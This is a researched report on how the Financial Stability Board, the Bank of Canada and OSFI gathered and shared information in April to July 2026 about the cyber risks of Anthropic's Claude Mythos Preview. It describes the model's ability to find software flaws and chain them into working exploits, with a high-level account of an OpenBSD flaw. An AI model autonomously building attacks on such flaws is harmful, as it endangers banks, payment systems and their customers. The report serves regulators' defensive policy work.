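# How the Financial Stability Board gathered and shared information on the risks of Claude Mythos

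## The Financial Stability Board, Claude Mythos and the April 2026 announcement

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), created in 2009 by the G20 group of large economies, coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and the European Union. In April 2026 it was gathering information from its members about Claude Mythos Preview ("Mythos"), an artificial intelligence model from the American company Anthropic. Mythos could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them with almost no human help, and regulators wanted to know how this could affect the banks and markets they oversee.

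Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, described the effort during the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Washington. In remarks that Bloomberg published and Claims Journal reprinted, he said the FSB would share what it had "so that everybody is working with the right information". The aim was to help regulators and central bankers judge the risk of autonomous cyberattacks, in which an AI system carries out an attack by itself. Macklem said there was no immediate attack or crisis, but AI was making it faster to find and exploit flaws, and institutions needed mature cyber defences. He also told reporters on a conference call that nobody yet knew the full implications and that policymakers were still in "early discussions", according to Narcity's *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips'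 with AI risks*, a Canadian Press report.

The phrase "right information" is vague. Sharing information solves the problem if regulators only lack a common set of facts, but it spreads errors if the information in circulation is wrong or inflated. Macklem promised only to pass on "the information that's available". In his published remarks, he gave no timetable and did not say who would check the material.

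Macklem said officials also had "work to do" on how severe the risk was compared with private credit and the global energy crisis. Private credit is lending to firms by funds and investors outside the banking system. In *New players, old risks*, a speech on 4 March, Macklem (2026) put that market in the trillions of dollars and said it is hard to judge because nobody regularly reprices the loans at market value, investors may struggle to get out, and banks and insurers have ties to the lenders. He mentioned AI as a source of growth and a user of credit, but did not mention cyberattacks.

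Six weeks later he had to rank Mythos against the energy shock and private credit. The energy shock was already happening, and private credit had at least produced some defaults to study, but with Mythos officials were weighing an attack that had not occurred. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) pointed out that cyber risk belongs to what banks call operational risk, which is harder to measure than the risk of bad loans or falling prices. By 31 August the FSB's chair was telling G20 finance ministers that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate threat to the financial system, according to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*.

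### What the FSB is and what it can do

The FSB's members are public authorities and international organisations. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) lists Canada's members as the Department of Finance, the Bank of Canada and the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal banking and insurance regulator. The US members are the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The IMF, the World Bank and two similar institutions also belong, as do the bodies that write international standards for banks, insurers and securities markets. The list includes no national cybersecurity agencies or technology companies. Their absence seldom matters when the subject is leverage or bank capital, but much of the technical knowledge about Mythos was initially held by people outside the membership. The Charter does allow committee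 chairs to invite non-members to their meetings, and the FSB's chair to bring private-sector representatives into particular sessions of the full membership.

That full membership meets as the Plenary, which alone can take decisions for the FSB. The FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* page lists 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions (the 24 plus the European Union), six from the international financial institutions and eight from the standard-setting and similar bodies. They are senior officials such as central bank governors, heads of supervisory agencies and deputy finance ministers. The Plenary approves the work programme and adopts all reports, recommendations and guidance by consensus, so a determined objector can delay a text. Between its meetings, a smaller Steering Committee keeps the work moving and is responsible for getting information to all members.

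Macklem chairs the Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities (the assessment committee). "Vulnerabilities" here means weaknesses in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing by hedge funds, that can turn a shock into a wider crisis, not flaws in software. The committee looks for these weaknesses and proposes action to the Plenary. Macklem said in his March speech that it connects what different authorities see in different markets, and that its job is not to predict the next crisis or prescribe policy. The FSB's *Members of Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities* shows that most seats belong to central bank governors and their deputies. Three members are American officials, from the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Treasury. Russia also has a seat, but its authorities have agreed not to attend FSB meetings for now.

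When the assessment committee finds a serious weakness, the Standing Committee on Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation (the supervisory cooperation committee) analyses it further or drafts a regulatory response. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, leads it and also sits on Macklem's committee. Another committee monitors whether members do what they have agreed to do. Macklem could therefore collect information about Mythos and propose a response, but only the Plenary could adopt FSB guidance for the world's banks.

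Most countries are not members of the FSB. It reaches some of them through six Regional Consultative Groups, which it set up in 2011 for the Americas, Asia, the Commonwealth of Independent States, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. An official from a member authority and one from a non-member authority jointly lead each group, according to the FSB's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* page. In the Americas, they come from the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Jamaica. The groups let non-members hear about the FSB's work and give their own view of the risks. In a review of the groups, the FSB (2020) said they reached about 70 non-member jurisdictions and that each typically met twice a year. That schedule suits financial risks that build slowly, but it is poorly suited to a software flaw that an attacker might use within days.

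The FSB has no power to compel anyone. Its Charter states that it creates no legal rights or obligations, and the FSB describes its method as "moral suasion and peer pressure". Members commit to implementing international standards and letting other members review their progress, but each national authority writes and enforces its own rules. The FSB's Secretariat in Basel has a staff of 40, most on loan from member authorities. National supervisors can send examiners into banks, but the FSB depends on what those supervisors are willing and legally able to share. Its Charter gives it no power to demand documents from an AI developer.

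None of this stopped the FSB from acting in April. Its Charter makes information exchange among financial authorities one of its tasks, so Macklem needed no new mandate to start asking for information. In March he had argued for pooling information on hedge funds' borrowing in bond markets, because money crosses borders and no single authority sees the whole picture. That reasoning applies only partly to Mythos. Supervisors can track hedge fund borrowing by combining what the banks and markets in their own countries report, but the most important facts about Mythos were held by one company and the organisations it had given access, so authorities could not learn them by pooling their reports.

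The two officials who spoke most prominently for the FSB that month also ran national central banks. Macklem told his March audience that he was wearing "two hats", as governor of the Bank of Canada and as chair of the assessment committee. Canada's own seat on the committee belongs to his senior deputy, Carolyn Rogers. Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, which makes him its principal spokesperson. Under the Charter, the FSB's chair owes duty entirely to the FSB and its membership when acting as chair, but there is no matching clause for the heads of committees. When Canadian banks tell the Bank of Canada about their defences, Macklem receives that information as governor. His role at the FSB does not make it FSB information, so someone has to approve sharing it with the FSB.

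### What Mythos could do and why Anthropic restricted it

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit is the technique or piece of code that uses the flaw, for instance to crash a machine, read private data or take control. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

One flaw that Mythos found shows how a software vulnerability and an exploit fit together. The flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security that many firewalls run on. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches of data have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch fell within the expected range but never checked the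 start. An attacker could send a report whose start was about two billion places away from any sensible value. The system's arithmetic then overflowed, and the start tested as both below the gap and above everything received so far, which should be impossible. OpenBSD deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the now-empty list, and crashed. The faulty code is the vulnerability, and the malicious report is the exploit. The flaw was 27 years old when Mythos found it, and OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it.

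According to Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an attacker could go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. The instruction was typically little more than a request to look for a security flaw in a given program. Mythos would then read the code, guess where a flaw might be, run the program to test the guess, and write a report with a demonstration attack.

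Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws worried Anthropic more than its ability to find them. Anthropic's previous best model was good at spotting flaws but almost never turned one into a working attack unaided, whereas Mythos often did. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no security training who asked for an attack in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this skill, especially the ability to join small exploits into a full attack, as a primary reason for the limited release. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for such work. The ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning, so other developers' models would probably soon have it too. Macklem likewise told reporters that Mythos was not a one-off and that regulators would need an ongoing way to handle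 such models.

Anthropic argued for holding the model back mainly because fixing software takes time. When it announced Mythos, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Most were "zero-days", flaws that the software's own developers had not known about, and a public release would have let attackers use the model to search for the same flaws before they were patched. A patch protects only the users who install it, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was and then target those who have not. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the time between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap". Banks face both risks because they run a lot of software written by other companies. They must wait for a patch and then fit it into systems that have to keep working.

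Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through its Project Glasswing programme so they could find and fix flaws in important software before similar models spread. It said it would not make Mythos generally available, and that before widely releasing models this capable it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to have the advantage eventually, but warned that the transition could be "tumultuous" and that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies released such models carelessly. Anthropic widened access over the following months, and in October it moved the programme's members into a broader scheme for security professionals.

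The restriction gave defenders a head start, but it also created the problem that the FSB then faced. Organisations with access could test the model on their own systems, while everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic published. JPMorganChase, an American company, was the only bank among the launch partners that Anthropic named.

### From 7 to 17 April

The financial authorities' response took shape over ten days:

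- **7 April.** Anthropic announced Mythos and Project Glasswing. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks at the Treasury in Washington.
- **10 April.** The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and other financial firms to discuss the model.
- **14 April.** Bailey, speaking at Columbia University in New York, said regulators had to understand quickly what Mythos meant.
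- **15 April.** FSB representatives discussed Mythos.
- **17 April.** Macklem spoke to reporters by phone from the IMF meetings.

The American meeting was private, and accounts of it come from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's sources said it was meant to ensure that banks knew of the possible risks and were taking precautions. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026) gave the same account, citing two sources of its own. Regulators class all the banks present as systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one could endanger the wider financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's attendance as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which was then in court over a Pentagon decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Kevin Hassett, the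 president's economic adviser, confirmed the urgency on television that Friday and said Anthropic had agreed to delay a public release until officials had "figured everything out".

The Canadian meeting is better documented. The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026) reported it, and a Bank of Canada spokesperson confirmed it by name to the Canadian Press (Karadeglija, 2026). Macklem later confirmed that he had spoken to Powell about the American approach. By mid-April, then, at least some communication between authorities went directly from one central bank to another rather than through the FSB.

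Bailey's remarks in New York were more dramatic than Macklem's. He said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", and in the same talk said regulators still had to "work out what this actually means", Schomberg and Bruce reported for Reuters in *BoEs Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*. Finance ministers and central bankers in Washington that week were focused mostly on the war in the Middle East and the energy shock. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) found that they had far more questions than answers about Mythos.

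Less is known about the FSB discussion on 15 April. Bloomberg mentioned it in one sentence of its report on Macklem's remarks, without saying whether the Plenary, the Steering Committee or some other group met. Bloomberg also reported a concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model. That concern helps explain why the FSB wanted to share information. If only a few American firms could try Mythos, supervisors elsewhere had few other ways to learn what it could do.

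The exact day of Macklem's remarks to Bloomberg is uncertain. Business Standard carried the Bloomberg report on 17 April as *Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos*. The text says the FSB discussion took place "on Wednesday", so the report appeared between 15 and 17 April. Macklem mentions a "premium" on strong cyber defences in both the Bloomberg and the Canadian Press reports. The two may draw on the same Friday call, but neither report makes this clear.

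Keeping the promise he made that week required several steps, in order. First, a national authority had to find out what its own banks and security agencies knew and decide how much of that it could pass to an international board. Regulators then had to get the missing facts from Anthropic, or obtain the model and test it. Someone had to check the claims and judge how much they mattered for financial stability. The FSB then had to share the result with its members, countries outside its membership and the public, without giving attackers instructions they could use. Finally, the shared information had to be turned into advice that a bank could act on. In Canada, the domestic work had begun by 10 April, a week before Macklem's call with reporters.

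## Gathering information at home: how Canada did it

Canada already had a forum for this, the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group (the Resiliency Group). Led by the Bank of Canada, it brings together the country's largest financial institutions and the authorities that oversee them. It deals with threats to the sector's operations, including cyber incidents, rather than bad loans or falling markets. The Bank could therefore gather the main institutions and authorities three days after Anthropic announced Mythos, without first negotiating who should attend.

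### The Resiliency Group

The Bank of Canada's *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group* page lists eight public authorities as members, including the Bank itself, the Department of Finance, OSFI, the federal deposit insurer, Quebec's financial regulator and the Communications Security Establishment, the national signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The member financial institutions are the six largest banks and Desjardins, a cooperative group based in Quebec. The group also includes the operators of systems that the other members rely on: Payments Canada, which clears and settles payments between banks; TMX Group, which owns the Toronto Stock Exchange and the clearing houses for securities and derivatives; and Interac, the debit and money-transfer network. Alexis Corbett, the Bank's chief operating officer, chairs the group, and the heads of information security at the Bank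 of Canada and National Bank are co-chairs.

The security agency's membership is especially useful for a problem like Mythos, and the FSB has no equivalent. In Canada, people who know how attacks work already belonged to the same group as people who know what happens when a payment system stops. But the group includes no stand-alone insurers and, apart from Desjardins, no smaller lenders. It also has no cloud or software companies, so banks can tell it which suppliers they use, but it has no members who know how soon those suppliers can produce a patch.

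The group normally runs projects such as crisis simulations. It can also be formally activated to coordinate the response to an actual or potential "systemic-level operational incident", meaning one that could threaten the financial system as a whole. Members then exchange details, discuss ways to resolve the problem, agree on joint steps to limit contagion and keep their public statements consistent. Members can also ask for a situational awareness meeting without activating the group or declaring an incident. The Bank's description of these meetings does not mention a coordinated response.

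### The meeting of 10 April

The Bank's spokesperson, Paul Badertscher, said the group had met "to share information and perspectives about developments regarding cyber-related events", according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canadian banks, regulators discussed Mythos AI, minister to meet with Anthropic*. The finance minister's office also confirmed the meeting. In a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, a person familiar with the discussions said the meeting was at the executive level and members were not discussing any active or imminent threat. None of these accounts included an agenda, an attendance list or any findings.

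No one said publicly which kind of meeting it was. It was probably a situational awareness meeting, because no attack was under way and the stated purpose was to share information. The group could instead have been activated, since activation can cover potential incidents and a model that finds flaws in every major operating system might count as one. But an activated group would be expected to coordinate its public statements, and there was little sign of that. The Bank said it was aware of the issue, OSFI described its own conversations with institutions, and the Canadian Bankers Association declined to comment on the meeting.

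An early, low-key meeting of this kind takes few resources and does not signal an emergency to markets. But participants can leave better informed without anyone being responsible for finding out more. Executives can commit money and staff on the spot, but the person who knows how long it takes to patch a payments server usually works several levels below them.

Banks may also be reluctant to admit weaknesses in front of competitors and their own supervisor. A group meeting is better for finding problems that banks share than for identifying the worst-prepared bank, which requires private conversations. OSFI said in April that it was having "active conversations with institutions" to assess the possible effect on the financial system. Authorities may also need to share information without the banks present. An IMF document from 2025 on Canada's cyber resilience lists a separate Canadian Financial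 Authorities Cyber & Technology Committee, whose name suggests it serves this purpose. The April press accounts do not mention it.

Four days after the 10 April meeting, no Canadian government department or company was on Anthropic's access list, according to *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026). So whatever the meeting's format, the members could compare their defences but could not test them against the model.

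### OSFI's email and the public bulletin

OSFI first responded in April, saying that it did not plan "short-term changes to its existing guidelines" and would keep sharing information on threats and defences in coordination with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), part of the Communications Security Establishment. This was defensible because OSFI already had guidelines on technology and cyber risk, third-party providers and operational resilience, and a rule written in the week of an announcement would have been based almost entirely on the developer's claims.

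On 29 April OSFI also emailed the chief technology, information security and risk officers of financial institutions, including the big banks and insurers, so its warning reached firms outside the Resiliency Group. OSFI wrote that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". Reuters obtained the email through a request under the Access to Information Act, and GDN Online carried its report. Officials had blacked out parts of the email, so the published quotations include the warning but little of the advice.

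Much of that advice is probably available elsewhere. OSFI's April bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says in nearly the same words as the email that recent advances "significantly compress the timeframe to respond to risks". It also names Mythos and offers "sound practices" based on existing guidelines. These similarities suggest that the two texts are identical or closely related, although neither document confirms this.

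The bulletin explains that less time matters because many institutions scan for flaws periodically and install patches on a fixed schedule. This works if attackers need weeks to turn a new flaw into an exploit. If a model can do it in hours, a bank that patches monthly may be exposed for most of the month, along with every other bank on a similar schedule. OSFI warned of "near-simultaneous exploitation" of institutions that work this way. This concerns a financial stability authority more than an attack on a single bank, since customers can turn to another bank when one is down but not when several are.

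OSFI suggested measures that institutions "can consider", including testing and installing patches faster, keeping an up-to-date inventory of the technology behind critical operations, and using AI to detect attacks. If a bank cannot patch at once, it can divide its network into sections and restrict access so that an intruder cannot get far. OSFI also acknowledged that frequent updates can cause outages, and that suppliers may struggle to keep their services running while they fix one flaw after another.

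OSFI posted a second bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 13 July, according to *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*, a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Reuters had sent OSFI questions about the April email the week before. The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* called the sequence "not subtle", implying that the questions had prompted publication. They may have affected the timing, but they are unlikely to explain the content, because a public version of the April email would have looked quite different. The bulletin deals mostly with banks' own use of AI: staff pasting confidential data into chatbots, models writing insecure code, and AI agents with more access than they need. It does not name Mythos, and it mentions the earlier warning in only one sentence.

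It is unclear when the April bulletin went online, because the page gives only the month. McCarthy Tétrault says OSFI published guidance on frontier AI in May, but the document number the law firm cites belongs to a Cyber Centre publication that OSFI lists separately. If the bulletin was online by May, the redactions in Reuters' copy hid very little. If it appeared only after Reuters' questions, everyone outside the regulated institutions waited more than ten weeks for advice that could have helped them.

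### Should the warning have been public?

A supervisor that warns banks privately can name weak products, describe what it has seen at other institutions and demand answers by a certain date without alarming depositors or helping attackers. Recipients of OSFI's most sensitive supervisory information must keep it confidential and may share it only with OSFI's permission. Nothing published shows that OSFI applied these rules to the April email.

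Private warnings also leave out people who need them. OSFI's mailing list does not include provincially regulated credit unions or a software supplier that serves five banks. A foreign supervisor can read a public bulletin the same day but would have to ask for a confidential one. Publishing warnings also lets outside security experts point out mistakes.

The case for publishing the April text looks stronger. If the bulletin reflects what OSFI sent, the email contained general security advice, with no names of exposed banks and nothing an attacker could use. The risk of causing alarm was also small, because newspapers had been reporting on Mythos and the 10 April meeting for more than two weeks. The public learned from the redacted release that the regulator was worried, but not what it had told banks to do. It would be better to publish the general warning on the day it goes to the banks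 and keep the confidential channel for questions about particular systems and suppliers.

### What the Bank of Canada said in May

Macklem appeared before two parliamentary committees in the first week of May. On 4 May he told members of the House of Commons that Canada was "probably lucky" that people from Anthropic had come to meet the government, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2026). The meeting depended on a foreign company's willingness to talk.

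According to the Standing Senate Committee on Banking, Commerce and the Economy's *Evidence* (2026), he told senators two days later that the Bank and the Cyber Centre were talking with both Anthropic and the banks to make sure they were ready. He also mentioned a committee that the Bank chairs and the banks sit on, whose work includes making sure that the system has the best information and shares it. He did not name the committee, but the description fits the Resiliency Group. So the work continued after 10 April, though he reported no findings from it. He thought the risks were "not really all that new" because AI mainly made attacks faster and easier. OSFI took much the same view, which helps explain why it relied on its existing guidelines.

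By the end of the month the Bank had made AI one of three key risks to the financial system, alongside global trade and geopolitics. The passage on AI in the Bank of Canada's *Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026) covers overvalued technology shares, heavy borrowing for data centres and cyberattacks, but does not name Mythos. The Bank wrote that firms will need to update their software more often and more quickly, which could itself disrupt operations. Presenting the Bank's assessment on 28 May, Senior Deputy Governor Carolyn Rogers said AI "may also increase the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber attacks" (Bank of Canada, 2026). A week later, OSFI's *Opening remarks to the Standing Senate Committee on Banking* (2026) included AI-fuelled cyber threats in a list of growing risks and did not mention Mythos either.

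The Bank of Canada also surveys risk managers in the financial sector every year. The 54 respondents to the 2026 survey answered between 23 February and 13 March, which the Bank notes was before Anthropic announced Mythos. They ranked cyber incidents second among the risks to their organisations, behind international economic and political risks. These results provide a baseline, and repeating the same questions could show how far Mythos changed risk managers' concern about cyberattacks.

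### What a national meeting has to find out

An authority that wants to give the FSB more than a general impression needs answers to four questions. Canada has published only parts of the answers.

**Which systems are exposed?** Each institution should list its critical operations, such as card payments or securities settlement, and the software that each one depends on. The list has to include old systems that nobody maintains any more, because they won't be patched. Following OSFI's advice to keep an inventory of technology assets would produce much of this information. The Bank has said publicly that an attack on a shared system could interrupt banking services, expose confidential data, or force trading and payments platforms offline. An outsider can't tell from this which Canadian systems contain software that Mythos can break into.

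No bank can work out alone which suppliers it shares with the others. Six banks might each regard the same remote-access program as a minor product, and only someone who combines their lists would see that one flaw could affect all six. This is the best argument for a joint meeting. The Bank's stability report confirms "widespread reliance" on shared systems, vendors and infrastructure, but its passage on AI names none of them. *AI and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* (Collins, 2026) points to growing dependence on a handful of American-owned cloud providers. Secrecy is easier to defend here than for OSFI's general warning, because attackers could use a detailed map of shared suppliers to choose targets.

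**How fast can they patch?** The group should ask how long it takes to install an urgent patch on the slowest critical system after the patch is released, and what happens when twenty urgent patches arrive in the same week. An average is of little use because an attacker needs only one unpatched system, and with only seven financial institutions in the group, publishing an average would reveal a fair amount about each of them. The group should also ask how often rushed updates have caused outages, because both the Bank and OSFI expect faster patching to bring that risk. Neither OSFI bulletin gives any figures for Canadian institutions.

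**Who has tested the model, and on what?** A bank may have access to Mythos without having used it on its own code, and a test on a practice network is weak evidence about a live payments system. A useful answer would state the version tested, the software examined, how many of the reported flaws were real, and whether the suppliers had been told. In April, almost certainly nobody in Canada had tested the model. After that, it became harder to establish who had.

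### Canadian access to Mythos

Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, met Anthropic executives on 14 April, a day after officials from his department were due to meet the company. He said he left the meeting confident in the government's safety measures, but would not say whether he had asked for access to the model, Osman and Hemmadi reported.

Seven weeks later, on 2 June, Solomon confirmed that the federal government had joined Project Glasswing and had access to Mythos, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). That day, Anthropic was expanding the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. The government has access through the Cyber Centre, and Solomon said it would help defenders understand flaws, test systems responsibly and protect critical infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Canadian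 government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*.

Giving the Cyber Centre access could help the banks even if none of them had it, because the centre's parent agency sits in the Resiliency Group and could pass on what it learns. But neither Solomon's statement nor his remarks to reporters mentioned testing software that banks use or sharing results with them. The government's access therefore does not show that anyone had examined the financial sector's systems.

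Solomon would not say which companies had access, and Anthropic declined to name any Canadian participants. Anthropic said the new members came from fields such as power, water, health care and communications. The reported examples did not include finance, but they were not complete lists, so banks may have been among the members. In mid-July Reuters still could not establish which Canadian banks, if any, were using Mythos, and some banks referred its questions to the Canadian Bankers Association. Bruce Ross, who leads Royal Bank of Canada's AI group, had said in June that the industry was "building our own AI defences", but this does not show whether his bank had used the model.

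A bank might say nothing about Claude Mythos because it has no access, because its agreement with Anthropic forbids disclosure, or because it does not want to be asked what the model found. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies, but OSFI can ask the banks directly. The FSB would need only the number of banks with access, not their names.

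## Passing national information to an international board

Before the FSB could receive what the Bank of Canada learned from its banks, someone had to decide what to send, in what form and to whom. The FSB has an established procedure for risks that develop more slowly, which is the best guide to how members would have expected to handle Mythos.

### The usual route

The assessment committee gets most of its material from its members. According to the FSB's *Vulnerabilities Assessment* page, it draws on monitoring by members including the IMF, the World Bank and securities regulators. A technical sub-committee, the Analytical Group on Vulnerabilities, supports it by examining new and changing risks. The committee then debates how much each risk matters, paying particular attention to risks that could spread from one country's financial system to another's, and reports to the Plenary. After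 meeting in person, the Plenary publishes a short version in a press release.

In its procedural guidelines, the FSB (2021) gives committee members at least five weekdays to consider a document and Plenary members at least eight. A paper that goes through both therefore needs at least 13 weekdays, plus the time it takes to write. Members can comment in writing, and the other members can see who made each comment. Anyone who misses the deadline counts as having no comments. In urgent cases, the FSB's chair can call extra meetings, and papers can go out later than usual.

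Members probably did not have a full paper on Mythos for the discussion on 15 April. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Under the ordinary timetable, documents for a Plenary meeting on 15 April were due by 3 April, and those for a committee meeting by 8 April. The discussion more likely relied on a paper sent at short notice, or on what people said at the meeting.

The surveillance framework the FSB published in September 2021 guides what the committee looks for. The framework's principles are to concentrate on weaknesses that matter globally, scan for them systematically, allow for differences among countries, and avoid duplicating other bodies' work. The committee separates weaknesses that are already material, which it monitors more closely, from those that may become material in the next two to three years or later.

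The framework also gives members common definitions of "vulnerability", "shock" and "resilience". Under these, a cyberattack is a shock, and a vulnerability is whatever lets the damage spread, such as many banks relying on the same supplier. A member that reports only on how well Mythos writes exploits describes a possible source of a shock, but the committee also needs to know about vulnerabilities such as the shared supplier. The framework's time bands are less useful here because they run in years, and the FSB discussed Mythos eight days after it was announced.

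The FSB and the IMF run a separate Early Warning Exercise for unlikely but very damaging events. They carry it out twice a year and present the findings to senior officials at the IMF's spring and annual meetings, according to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023). The IMF tends to lead on economic and government-debt risks, and the FSB on regulation and supervision. An AI-run attack on a payment system that many banks share would be a natural subject for the exercise.

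Brooks, Clarke and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination Critical to Ensuring the Early Warning Exercise Is Effective*, interviewed officials about how the exercise worked in practice. At the FSB, the Secretariat listed possible risks. The Analytical Group collected data on them, mostly straight from national members, and estimated how likely and how damaging each risk was. The assessment committee could then suggest other topics or a different approach, and the Plenary approved the final list. The committee's chair typically presented it to finance ministers and central bank governors in 15 minutes, with a few slides and no supporting document.

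Officials avoided putting more on paper because they feared a leak. The IMF's *Forewarned is forearmed* (2010) explained that the IMF also wanted to encourage a candid exchange of views. But ministers had to understand a complicated warning after hearing it once, remember it and pass it on at home. Brooks and colleagues recommended publishing a short summary. The FSB and IMF may have changed their practice since 2013, but this way of sharing would work badly for warnings about Mythos. The person who most needs the warning is a bank's head of information security, who would hear it only after several people had passed it on. The contents of the spring 2026 exercise are confidential, so outsiders cannot know whether it covered Mythos.

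### What is documented about April

Bloomberg's report, reprinted by Claims Journal (2026), confirms the collection of information, the 15 April discussion and the plan to share the information. It does not mention a questionnaire, template, deadline or circulated summary, or say which members had contributed. The recent entries on the FSB's *Vulnerabilities Assessments* page include a Plenary meeting in London and Bailey's August letter to the G20, but no such questionnaire, template or summary.

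The FSB's guidelines make its discussions confidential and bar the Secretariat from publishing meeting summaries or lists of agreed actions, which members read on a secure website. If the 15 April meeting followed the guidelines, members had a final summary by 15 May, and it may record exactly what they asked one another for.

Asking each member in turn at a meeting is quick but produces general impressions. A written questionnaire takes longer, but it makes answers easier to compare and shows who has not replied. Members are free not to reply, because the FSB's Charter does not commit them to supplying information.

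The rule that silence means "no comments" works for a draft report but would be misleading in a request for facts. If a country leaves a question about Mythos blank, its banks may have found nothing, nobody may have looked, or the law may forbid an answer. A good request would ask members which of these applies.

### What a member can safely send

The FSB's guidelines ask members to keep one another's non-public information confidential and to get written consent before referring to it in a publication. They make an exception where the law compels disclosure. Reuters, for example, obtained OSFI's April email through Canada's access-to-information law. An authority that sends a document to two dozen other jurisdictions has to consider their disclosure laws as well as its own. The guidelines are also not legally binding. How much an authority should send therefore depends on what the information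 is.

General threat assessments are the easiest to share. The authority that wrote one can normally pass it on, but should first get the agreement of any intelligence agency whose material it used. A leak would do little harm because it would mainly reveal that officials were worried, which they were already saying publicly in April.

Summarising a threat assessment risks leaving out where the information came from. Suppose ten authorities tell the FSB that Mythos can break into banking software. This is strong evidence if all ten have tested the model, but if they have only read Anthropic's announcement, the FSB has one claim repeated ten times. Each authority should therefore say whether it tested the model itself, heard from someone who did, or is relying on the developer.

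Supervisors need legal clearance to share findings about named firms, and FSB membership does not exempt them. Secrecy laws differ between countries, and a supervisor may be allowed to tell a foreign counterpart something about a bank they both oversee without being allowed to tell the whole FSB.

Authorities often get round this by combining the figures for several firms. *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* describes how 31 central banks and supervisors report on their international banks to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the FSB in Basel. They share some of the non-public figures with one another, but only in aggregate. The FSB has sometimes collected non-public data on individual firms when it had no other source. A 2018 Plenary statement, reposted by Finadium, confirms that it collects such data and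 that members agreed to develop a framework to protect it. Such safeguards take time to develop, and when the FSB planned a common reporting framework after the 2008 financial crisis, it wanted wide consultation and attention to confidentiality rules before anyone used it.

Combined figures can hide the connections between firms. If an authority reported that four of its country's seven large banks take over a week to install an urgent patch, the FSB would learn that patching is slow. It would not learn whether all four are waiting for the same supplier, which matters more for financial stability. The authority could solve this by naming the supplier but not the banks, but it should then restrict who sees the answer.

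If findings about named banks leaked, customers and investors might withdraw money from a bank that its supervisor considered weak, and attackers would know which banks to target first. Other banks would also be less frank with their supervisors next time.

Details of unfixed software flaws should not go to the FSB. The software's maintainers need them to write a patch, and security agencies may need them to help users protect themselves in the meantime, but central bank governors can do neither. A leak could lead to an attack within hours. Even a vague description is riskier than it used to be, because an attacker with a model like Mythos might only need to know which product to examine.

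A summary of an unfixed flaw leaves out the details an expert would need to confirm that the flaw is real. The assessment committee has little need for those details, since it is not the right body to check software. It can use simpler facts: how many serious unfixed flaws affect software that banks widely use, when the suppliers expect to release patches, and whether banks can protect themselves until then.

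The FSB already has some ways to limit who sees what. Each committee has its own restricted web page, and the FSB can limit some pages to Secretariat staff who have signed a specific confidentiality agreement. Members can object before a Plenary document goes to the Regional Consultative Groups. They could also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour codes senders use to show how far recipients may share information. A general assessment could then circulate widely while a list of shared suppliers stayed within the committee.

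### Common terms and a common form

The FSB cannot add up answers from 25 jurisdictions if they describe the same problem in different words. Its main tool for preventing this is the *Cyber Lexicon* (2023), a list of definitions first published in 2018 with 50 terms and later extended by six. The FSB encourages use of the lexicon but does not require it, and does not intend the definitions for the legal interpretation of international agreements or private contracts.

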